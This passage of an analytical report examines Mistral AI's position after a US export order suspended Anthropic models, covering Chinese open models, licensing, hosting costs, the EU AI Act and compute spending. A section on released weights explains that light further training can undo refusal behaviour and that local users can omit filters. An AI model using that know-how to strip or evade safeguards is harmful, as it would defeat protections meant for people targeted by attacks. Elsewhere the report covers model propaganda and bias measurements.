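Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which was sent to Anthropic as a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

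Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

#### The legal basis

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

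Mayer Brown considers the use of these powers new in several ways:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no code or technology.
- It applied rules about particular countries to every foreigner in the world.

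Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's authority.

The difference between using a model remotely and downloading it is central to Mistral's case. The government could stop foreigners from using Fable 5 because every request went to machines that Anthropic controlled. It could not have recalled weights that customers had already downloaded, although it might have made it illegal for people under American jurisdiction to keep using them.

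#### How the restriction ended

On 26 June, a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations and their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when more partners, including foreign ones, could get Mythos 5.

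Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. This will give officials a better chance to object before foreign customers depend on a model.

The practical damage in Europe was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies could have built anything important on it, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. Europeans were more alarmed that a letter to one company could end their access overnight. The order's security benefit was doubtful. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that the order could not restrict. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was minor, but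 researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong.

### How Europe reacted

According to Euronews (2026), the European Commission said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the order in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026) and called for faster investment in research and computing capacity. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) found similar calls from politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands.

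Governments also looked for ways to keep using the American models. At the G7 summit in Évian, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access despite the restriction, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). This would weaken Mistral's argument by making a sudden cut-off less likely for allied countries, although the United States would still decide who counted as trusted.

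In *Dependance Day ?* (2026), the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, which advises the French government, described the order as the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warning about. It gave two earlier examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American presidential order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council still thought a large and lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software was unlikely.

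Mistral used the attention within days, when Mensch announced that a new open-weight model would follow that summer (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »*). In September Bergqvist, without naming Anthropic, told Landauro and Howcroft that there was "politics involved" in access to AI.

There is less evidence of what buyers did. In August, five organisations backed Mistral's plan for European computing capacity: ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts. Amadeus's chief executive, Luis Maroto, gave "operating continuity" as one reason. 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026) suggests being non-American had already helped Mistral's revenue. Yet Bergqvist said growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America, so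 fear of American power can't explain all of Mistral's new business.

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *Le timing est cruel* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that it came close to Claude Opus 4.8 and matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some coding tests. Buyers who wanted a model that Washington could not switch off therefore had a strong, free alternative to Mistral's.

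### Public contracts and European policy

Governments are natural customers for private AI, and some have signed agreements with Mistral. In December 2025 the French Ministry for the Armed Forces awarded Mistral a framework agreement, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. The agreement gives the armed forces and related public bodies access to Mistral's tools, under the supervision of the defence AI agency AMIAD. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how much the ministry will spend.

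Luxembourg signed a strategic partnership with Mistral in June 2025, covering defence, research and digital government, more than a year before it bought shares in the company. Caisse des Dépôts followed in May 2026. In *Mistral AI: Sovereignty as a Business Model*, Szczepanski (2026) argues that such deals let Mistral turn its technical weakness into a commercial advantage, because it can compete on local installation and control of data.

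Demand for sovereign AI extends beyond Europe. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) announced a partnership with the Saudi company HUMAIN to develop sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East. Mistral is a foreign supplier to Saudi customers, so the attraction is local control and a wider choice of suppliers. This fits Mistral's definition of sovereignty better than the European political one.

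European policy supports companies like Mistral more through investment than through guaranteed orders. In mid-June the French government announced €655 million for AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory next to American spending. The same month, the European Commission proposed a package that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, DigiconAsia reports. It includes a new Chips Act, which seeks €120 billion of investment by 2035. The European Parliament and national governments were expected to negotiate for 18 to 24 months, so the laws are unlikely to help Mistral before 2028.

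In June, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique judged that Europe's ambition fell short and called for a "European preference" in public procurement, under which public bodies would favour European suppliers. This could matter more to Mistral than subsidies, because regular orders would also help it borrow for data centres.

A narrower French law already requires the state to protect especially sensitive data in commercial clouds from access by non-European authorities. Cloud providers usually prove they offer this protection with SecNumCloud, a security label from the French cybersecurity agency. To qualify, a provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may own no more than 24% of it individually or 39% together.

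This limit could be a problem for Mistral if it wants the label for its own cloud. Its total non-EU ownership could be above or below 39%, counting the American stakes from its early rounds and the shares that Samsung and American firms bought in September. Mistral can avoid the problem by selling through a host that has the label, such as Outscale, but then it has to share the revenue.

### Ownership and the reach of American law

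Mistral's headquarters and founders are in France, and no foreign investor is known to have control. A foreign buyer could change that. In *Préserver Mistral AI*, a written question to the French government, the member of parliament Sophia Chikirou cited press reports that Apple was considering a takeover, but none has happened. France can block takeovers by non-European buyers in sensitive sectors, including AI, so a sale against the government's wishes is unlikely.

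American law can apply to a customer's data without any change of ownership. The Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a company under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Europe. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French approval.

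A European bank that runs a Mistral model in Microsoft's cloud is using a French model on machines controlled by an American company. Microsoft may have to obey an American order to hand over data or stop the service, even if the bank chooses a data centre in Paris, because American law applies to the company wherever its machines are. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique said that hosting in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off.

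Mistral's own cloud is better protected, though not completely. Mistral does business in the United States and processes some customers' requests there, so American courts could claim authority over at least part of its operations. Any American sub-processors would also have to obey orders from American authorities. A customer that needs certainty should check who the sub-processors are and what each one does, since a company that sends invoices matters much less than one that runs the servers.

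### Data centres and chips

In Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026), Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute, an independent research organisation, argue that the EU wrongly treats cloud computing and AI as separate markets. Companies run most AI in the cloud, and American firms dominate the European cloud market. If Europe encourages companies to adopt AI without changing who owns the cloud, it may increase the dependence it wants to reduce.

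Mistral's answer is to build its own data centres. Le Recul gives the targets as up to 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027 and up to 1 gigawatt by the end of 2030. This would address the criticism if European customers use the capacity, but Microsoft is already a large customer for it. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique warned in June that data centres in France would not solve the problem if they mainly served American technology companies.

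The chips are harder to replace. Mistral's computing platform uses Nvidia processors, and no European company makes a comparable chip in large numbers. The main alternatives are American or Chinese. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, in factories that need ASML's machines. That gives Europe some bargaining power, but ASML can't supply Mistral with processors.

Mistral's growth will increase this dependence. An AI data centre uses roughly 2 kilowatts for each advanced chip, including cooling and other equipment, so filling 200 megawatts of capacity would take about 100,000 chips, and 1 gigawatt about 500,000. Mistral would have to buy most of them over the next four years, and then start replacing the oldest.

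The American government has already considered limiting chip sales within the EU. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let France and nine other EU countries buy advanced chips almost freely, while limiting sales to the rest, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it. A restriction on France looks unlikely, since Nvidia would lose sales and is a shareholder in Mistral. But few people expected the government to cut off allies' access to an AI model before it did so in June 2026.

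### The dispute over GLM-5.2

On 11 August 2026, Mistral announced that it would offer other developers' open models on its cloud, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This meant selling a Chinese model to customers who had come to Mistral for European independence. Mistral AI's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) states that Mistral serves the model unmodified.

Le Recul argues that the decision made commercial sense but changed the meaning of "sovereign" in Mistral's contracts. The word now described where the model ran and who operated it, not who had made it. That meaning fits Mistral's four areas of control, but probably not what many European buyers had assumed.

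Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, said GLM-5.2 was an excellent open-weight model that everyone loved, and that he saw no good reason to leave it out. According to The French Tech Journal, Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral was giving customers a choice while offering "regional controls" to protect their data.

Mensch's reply is a good answer to the fear that data will go to China. Mistral runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so Z.ai does not receive customers' requests. The licence lets anyone use and change the model, so Z.ai also can't withdraw the published version. On both points, a Chinese open model in a European data centre gives customers more security than a closed American model.

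The reply doesn't deal with what the model learned in training. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected 4,409 answers to questions on subjects sensitive to Beijing from models that European organisations offer. GLM, accessed through Mistral, repeated propaganda or refused to answer in 64% of cases in Chinese and 47% in English, and moving the model to Europe does not change these answers.

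Mistral's own models also had problems in Chinese. Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but none of the 10 in French and English. Large 4, its newest flagship, refused in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Mistral did not respond to Mendès France's questions.

The results don't show where the bias in Mistral's models came from. It could have come from Chinese internet text, much of which has passed through state censorship, or from training data generated by Chinese models. Mendès France found that Amália, the Portuguese government's model, denied well-documented facts in 26 of 36 answers, while the European model it was built on never did. Amália's developers had used the Chinese model DeepSeek to generate some of its safety data.

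Political bias can affect a model's code as well as its answers about Tiananmen, so it could matter to a bank that uses GLM to write software. Mendès France cites a 2025 test in which the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek wrote unsafe code 27% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% when it didn't. CrowdStrike did not test GLM. Customers can test and retrain an open model more thoroughly than a closed one to find and reduce such problems. Mistral's argument would be stronger if it did this work itself or published test results with each outside model.

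The Chinese influence began before GLM. Le Recul reports that Mistral Large 3 uses DeepSeek V3's network design, with fewer but larger components. Mistral appears to have trained its own weights from scratch. It doesn't depend on DeepSeek's permission to use the design, because DeepSeek published it for others to use and can't take it back. But the reuse means that some of the research behind Europe's leading model came from China.

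American pressure is a more immediate risk. Z.ai has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025. The list restricts what companies may supply to Z.ai and does not by itself forbid them to use its published models. But Le Recul reports that four days after Mistral's announcement, Washington said it would ask its partners to choose sides. If Washington made them give up Chinese models, Mistral might have to choose between GLM and its American customers and suppliers.

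The French cloud companies OVHcloud and Scaleway and several German universities also offer Chinese models, so Mistral's customers could easily have found them elsewhere if it had refused to host them. Ducellier (2026), in *IA : « Les modèles chinois s’affirment comme des alternatives »*, reports that Chinese models now process more than half of the text that language models handle worldwide.

Mistral's best protection against this criticism is a strong model of its own. *Le modèle français Mistral Large 4 passe en open source* (Boero, 2026) reports that Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. European customers uneasy about GLM can now download a recent French alternative, although Mistral still offers Z.ai's models.

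### What would keep running if a supplier withdrew?

The effect of a withdrawal depends on where the customer runs the model:

| What stops | Open model on the customer's servers | Open model in Mistral's European cloud | Open Mistral model in an American cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed American model | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| An American cloud company's service | no effect | little effect, unless Mistral relies on it | the service stops, and the customer has to move the model |
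| New Nvidia chips for Europe | runs for years on existing chips | runs, but Mistral can't expand | runs, but capacity in Europe may become scarce |
| Z.ai's work on GLM | GLM runs, without new versions | GLM runs as long as Mistral offers it | no effect |
| Mistral's own service | runs, without updates or support | the service stops, and the customer has to move the model | runs if the host keeps it |

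A customer with its own servers would mainly be limited by the life of its chips. Meta published failure figures from training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024. In 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. That is equal to about 9% of the chips a year:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1%

If every fault destroyed a chip and the customer had no replacements, about 75% of the chips would still work after three years and 62% after five. Actual losses would probably be smaller, because technicians can repair some faults and answering requests usually strains chips less than training. A ministry that bought a third more chips than it needed could therefore expect to keep its system at full capacity for at least three years. Nvidia's software would also keep working but would get no new security fixes, which matters less if the servers are disconnected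 from the internet.

Moving from an American cloud to a European one would be much faster than replacing chips, but it would still interrupt service. Copying the weights takes hours, but finding free servers, reconnecting the bank's other systems and repeating security tests could take weeks or months. If many companies had to move at once, Europe might not have enough capacity. A customer can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the weights and reserving servers with a second host in advance.

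Mistral, not the customer, decides how long a model stays available in its cloud. Its page for GLM-5.2 is dated 6 August 2026, and by 29 September the company had marked the model as deprecated and told customers to use GLM 5.3 for new work. Deprecation usually comes before removal. A customer that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it.

A model may keep running long after it has stopped being good enough. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 within four months of releasing it. A two-year-old model may still be good enough to sort documents or answer staff questions. But in cybersecurity, attackers with newer models would find weaknesses that the old one misses, so a ministry that lost access to new models could fall behind within months, even with all its servers working.

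## Why does Mistral release open models, and how does it earn money from them?

Mistral releases model weights because it sells customers control over their AI, which they lack if they depend on the developer's servers. Free weights also attract developers who may later become paying customers. Mistral earns money by running models for customers, adapting them, renting out computers and selling licences for uses that its free licences exclude.

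### What a user can do with open weights

Users can run a downloaded model privately, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), or compress it to fit on fewer chips. They don't pay the developer for each request. Mistral's page for Medium 3.5 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 91,000 downloads in a month, 13 fine-tuned versions and 34 compressed versions.

The developer of a closed model can raise its price, refuse some kinds of request, or withdraw it. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the fine-tuned version stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls.

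Open weights still give users less than open-source software does. Programmers can read a program's source code, correct one line and rebuild the program. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, and developers usually keep the training data private. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that Mistral published the model's weights but no information about its training data. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild the model or check what it was trained on, which is one reason nobody could trace the source of the bias in Mistral's Chinese answers.

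Mistral (2026) calls its Small 4 model "fully open source", as many AI companies do when a model's licence is permissive. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also expects AI developers to publish their training code and a detailed description of their training data. Mistral's Large 3 has an open-source licence but doesn't meet the Initiative's wider requirements for AI.

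### Mistral's models and their licences

The table covers Mistral's main general and coding models. Mistral's *Model weights* lists the sizes and licences of most of the older ones, and most of the dates come from the version numbers in Mistral's *Models Overview*.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | Apache 2.0 | free |
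| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | Apache 2.0 | free |
| Mistral Large 1 | February 2024 | undisclosed | weights withheld | paid service only |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | Apache 2.0 | free |
| Codestral 22B | May 2024 | 22 billion | Mistral Non-Production | separate licence needed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Mistral Research | separate licence needed |
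| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | 24 billion | Apache 2.0 | free |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | undisclosed | weights withheld | paid service only |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 | free |
| Ministral 3 | December 2025 | 3, 8 and 14 billion | Apache 2.0 | free |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | 123 billion | modified MIT | free, except for companies with large revenue |
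| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | 119 billion | Apache 2.0 | free |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | modified MIT | free, except for companies with large revenue |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight | free, except for companies that sell model hosting |

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, so a model with more of them needs more memory. Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, or piece of a word (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*). This design, called a mixture of experts, makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but a server still has to hold all the weights in memory.

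Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use a model, change it and sell access to it. Mistral's Research and Non-Production licences allowed experiments but not commercial work. Mistral still does not release some specialised models openly, such as its document reader OCR 4.1, which it labels "Premier", its term for models it sells commercially.

In 2024 Mistral gave away its smaller models and charged for its best ones. It broke with that practice in December 2025 by releasing Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, then began to restrict its top models again. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5* treated the model's licence as a break with Apache 2.0, although Devstral 2 had carried a similar licence since December 2025.

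Large 4's licence restricts a different group of companies. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a company of any size can use the model internally, or build it into software it sells, without paying Mistral. But a company that sells "Model as a Service", or whose affiliate does, needs a licence from Mistral for every commercial use. The term covers services that let outsiders access the model over a network and largely control its inputs, settings or training data.

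Mistral has therefore stopped charging its largest potential users for the weights and now charges companies that would compete with its own hosting. A large bank had to negotiate with Mistral to run Medium 3.5 on its own servers, but it can run Large 4 for free. A small hosting company could sell access to Medium 3.5 without negotiating, but it needs Mistral's permission to sell access to Large 4.

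The boundary is unclear for products such as chatbots, where customers can type whatever they like. Cornelißen points out that the licence doesn't define when these customers have "meaningful control over the inputs". Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, has a clearer rule, requiring a separate agreement only from groups with revenue above $20 million.

### Why give the weights away?

Mensch presents openness partly as a matter of principle. When Mistral published Large 4's weights, he said open source would keep the most advanced AI from ending up with a few companies (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*). His commercial argument is that closed providers have too much power over their customers. In July he warned businesses that such providers keep their data and compete with them (Stan, 2026, *Mistral CEO*).

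In *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026), Lample applies the argument to computer security. He told Ortiz that companies can build their defences on an open model without fearing that the developer will suddenly withdraw it.

Customers who use Mistral's own service get less of this benefit, as its deprecation of GLM-5.2 showed. Mistral (2026) also marked Medium 3.5 as deprecated on 31 October, six months after its release, and told customers to use Large 4 for new work.

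Releasing open models also brought Mistral, then an unknown company, more attention than most start-ups could have bought with advertising. According to Asplund, Mistral 7B was the first open-weight model to come close to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a fraction of the running cost. By mid-2024, Mistral's models had passed 100 million downloads, and 150,000 developers were using its platform.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released stronger free models in December 2024 and January 2025. Mistral responded by concentrating on private installations, software tools and help with using them. DeepSeek's releases probably also reduced the revenue Mistral gave up by making Large 3 free later in 2025, because customers who wanted a large free model already had one.

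### How each source of income works

Mistral's simplest product is hosting. A customer's software sends text to a model on Mistral's machines, and Mistral charges per million tokens the model reads or writes. Mistral also sells subscriptions to finished products, mainly Vibe, an agent that writes code and does office work such as building spreadsheets. Deutscher notes that customers can run Vibe on their own premises, which helps in regulated industries.

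A company that wants to build its own agents can pay for Studio. Studio connects a model to the company's data, retries failed steps and stores each version so developers can go back to an earlier one after a mistake.

Customised training is for customers whose work differs too much from anything in a general model's training data. A chipmaker, for example, might want a model that can interpret the company's fault reports. Mistral sells a product called Forge, which has tools to generate artificial training examples, train a model on the customer's material and then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. Mistral used the same training environment for Large 4, so its research spending also improves Forge.

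Many customers lack the staff to do this, so Mistral sends engineers to work inside their organisations. The engineers choose the tasks, connect the model to existing systems and measure whether it helps. Customers then pay for updates and repairs through support contracts. This work is harder for rivals to copy than the weights, but Mistral has to hire more engineers to serve more customers this way, whereas it can expand a hosted service by adding chips.

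Mistral earns money by selling commercial licences for uses that the free terms exclude. It doesn't publish a price but invites companies to ask for one. The new terms for Large 4 make other hosting companies the most likely buyers, and Cornelißen found the model in Microsoft's Foundry and on an Nvidia service the day after Mistral released the weights.

Mistral also rents out computing power, which customers can use to train or run any model. It started this business with Fluidstack, a company that operates large groups of AI chips, and bought Koyeb, whose software lets customers run applications without managing servers. This income doesn't depend on Mistral having the best model, but Mistral has to spend heavily on buildings and chips before the first customer pays.

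### An insurer chooses where to run Small 4

Suppose an insurer wants Small 4 to summarise 100,000 claims a month. Each claim file has 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, and each summary has 2,000 tokens. The model therefore reads 1 billion tokens a month and writes 200 million.

Mistral charges $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. The monthly bill is:

1,000 × $0.15 + 200 × $0.60 = $270

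Melious, a rival host, charges the same numbers in euros, according to its *Mistral Small 4 119B Instruct*. The Apache 2.0 license lets Melious sell access to the model without paying Mistral.

To run the model itself, the insurer needs at least four Nvidia H100 chips. Together they have 320 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model, which *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Willison, 2026) lists as a 242-gigabyte download. Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, running four chips all month costs $7,300.

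| Option | Cost per month | Cost per claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's service | $270 | 0.3 cents | claims leave the insurer's systems |
| Melious | €270, or about $314 | 0.3 cents | the same, and shorter documents (60,000 tokens against 256,000) |
| Four rented chips | $7,300, plus staff | 7.3 cents | the chips sit idle most of the time |

Self-hosting costs 27 times as much as Mistral's service, because the insurer pays for the chips even when nobody uses them. Self-hosting would break even at about 2.7 million claims a month, if four chips could handle that many. An insurer with ordinary volumes would choose its own servers for confidentiality or guaranteed access rather than to save money. The insurer might prefer Melious if it wanted a second supplier in case Mistral's service failed.

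The example also shows why Mistral can't rely on hosting small models for its income. This customer would pay it $3,240 a year, and Mistral would need about 300,000 such customers to reach its target of $1 billion. If Mistral charged $1,500 a day for an engineer, it would earn as much from just over two days of work as from a year of summaries.

Large 4 would earn Mistral more, because the same work costs $1,120 a month at $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written. Self-hosting is also less attractive, because the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four B200 or B300 chips, which is still far more than the insurer needs for this job.

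### What if others give away the same thing?

When a company publishes a model it paid to train, others can sell access to it for less. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM offered Large 3 as soon as it came out, according to TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI released Mistral 3 Large and Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0*. These companies have far larger clouds than Mistral, and the licence didn't require them to share their income with it. Medium 3.5 has a more restrictive licence, and Hugging Face showed no outside host for it in August 2026. The licence may have kept hosts away, though weak demand could also explain their absence.

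Large 4's licence protects Mistral from other companies hosting that model, but not from competing models. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all publish weights, and the best Chinese open models still scored higher than Large 4 on a general index in October. Mistral listed Large 4 at $1.36 and $4.18 per million tokens when the preview began and had cut both prices by about half by the time it published the weights. Lower running costs may explain part of the cut. Even after the cut, a task from the testing firm Artificial Analysis cost an average of $2.06 to run with Large 4 and $0.60 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though it cost $5.01 with Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

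Mistral also earns money from its competitors' open models. It sells access to GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it hosts on its own service but did not pay to train. If that business grew large enough, investors might ask why Mistral spends so much on training its own models.

Paul Murphy, who invested in Mistral for Lightspeed in 2023 and was the first investor on its board, answered some of these objections the day after the funding round. He told Butcher (2026), in *Mistral’s first investor says it is “uniquely positioned”*, that trained models would increasingly become commodities and the value would move to fine-tuning, reasoning and applications. He argued that large companies care most about solving a business problem, and also about errors, speed and price, so many don't need a frontier model. But he said they need help installing a model, and some want a Western supplier. He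 also said Chinese open models can need huge amounts of memory.

The argument about help with installation is well supported. Mistral's recurring revenue grew about twentyfold, though from a very small base, in the year after DeepSeek gave away its best models, so free alternatives didn't stop companies from paying Mistral. Murphy's point about memory applies better to Small 4 than to Large 4, which came out a month after he spoke and has a trillion parameters.

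The claim of being "uniquely positioned" was already doubtful in September and is more so now. By then Google and OpenAI had published open-weight models, and the American start-up Reflection AI announced another, Beam, on 5 October. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 was well ahead of Beam at coding. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). Like Mistral, Amazon can give a model away because it sells the computing power to run it, and Amazon sells far more than Mistral does.

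The US government can't disable a downloaded copy of Ergo, so the model also suits European customers who fear another order like the one in June. But Amazon may stop publishing new versions, or Europeans may not be allowed to have them. Mistral's advantage is therefore greatest with customers who expect to need European updates and engineers for many years. Its nationality matters much less to a company that just wants a capable model on its own server today.

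### Released weights cannot be recalled

The same permanence creates a safety problem. If people misuse a closed model, its developer can block their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June. The developer of an open model can release a safer version, but it can't make people install it or delete the copies they already have. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked an older model that the company had never meant to publish, and the weights spread quickly.

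Users can also remove protections. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of further training can undo this. A separate filter, such as Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August, offers no better protection against a determined attacker, because someone running a model at home can leave it out. The developer therefore has to judge the danger before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

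Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 on its own servers for three weeks before it published the weights. During that time, security companies, selected partners and government authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. Mistral then warned that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and promised to strengthen its safeguards over the coming months. Anyone who runs the model themselves will get those improvements only if they install a new version, which attackers have no reason to do.

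Mistral argues that it should still publish its models because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Fixing a security flaw often begins with proving that someone can exploit it, and several closed models refuse to do that. An open model is useful here because a security team can't wait for permission during an attack. But an attacker can use the same proof, and neither the developer nor the authorities can see who is running a downloaded model.

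The main safety result that Mistral published with the weights is that Large 4 refused, on average, 96.6% of the hacking requests in three public tests of harmful behaviour, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is a marked change from Mistral's earlier documentation, which described its downloadable models as "not tuned for safety" so that users could set their own rules. Because the refusal rate was measured on the model as Mistral published it, it is only weak evidence of how a copy retrained to comply would behave.

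### How the EU AI Act treats open models

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, since August 2025. Their developers must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Open models are exempt from the first two duties because outsiders can study them directly. The summary describes the data only in general terms, so no one could use it to rebuild a model.

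The Act's exemption requires a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said a licence doesn't qualify if some commercial uses need a separate agreement. Small 4's Apache licence qualifies. Large 4's probably doesn't, because hosting companies need Mistral's permission, and Medium 3.5's has a similar problem because of its exception for large companies. A ministry may still be able to run a model for years under a licence that doesn't qualify.

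The exemption also disappears for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen gives the time as roughly two months. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the theoretical maximum is:

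3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 60 days × 86,400 seconds = 4.9 × 10²⁵

Large 4 would have crossed the threshold if the chips averaged just over 20% of their top speed. Big training runs often reach 30% to 40%, although mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

Mistral must test any model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whatever the model's licence. In 2025 it also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits developers to a written safety framework and a risk report for each such model. Those reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so the authorities may know much more about Large 4 than the public does. Mistral has promised a detailed technical report on the model and keeps customer documentation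 on its AI Governance Hub website.

The Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. Mistral could close its own Large 4 service and remove the download page, but it could not retrieve the copies people already have.

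## What can €3 billion buy, and is it enough to compete?

If Mistral spent the whole €3 billion on data centres and chips, it would get about 63 megawatts of AI computing capacity, or roughly 200 megawatts if lenders paid most of the cost. That would put it level with the smaller Chinese laboratories as they were in 2025, but still far behind the American companies. Anthropic has committed to spend the same amount every 18 days over the coming year.

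### From euros to megawatts

Companies measure the size of AI data centres in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At the exchange rate of 8 September 2026, the total cost is €43 million to €52 million per MW, with a midpoint of €47 million.

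Mistral's own purchases give a similar figure for the chips. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from banks, and *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* reports that the loan paid for more than 13,000 Nvidia processors at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. That is at most $64,000 per chip, or $32 million per megawatt if each chip uses 2 kilowatts including cooling, which is close to Nvidia's $35 million. Prices may be higher now because memory became much more expensive during 2026.

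Loans increase the capacity that Mistral can build with its own money:

capacity = Mistral's own money ÷ (cost per megawatt × share of the cost that Mistral pays itself)

Mistral could also rent. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the data-centre company IREN $9.7 billion over about five years for 200 MW of capacity with Nvidia chips, or €8.3 million per megawatt per year. At these prices, €3 billion would go this far:

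| Use of the €3 billion | Capacity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Buy everything outright | 63 MW | no debt |
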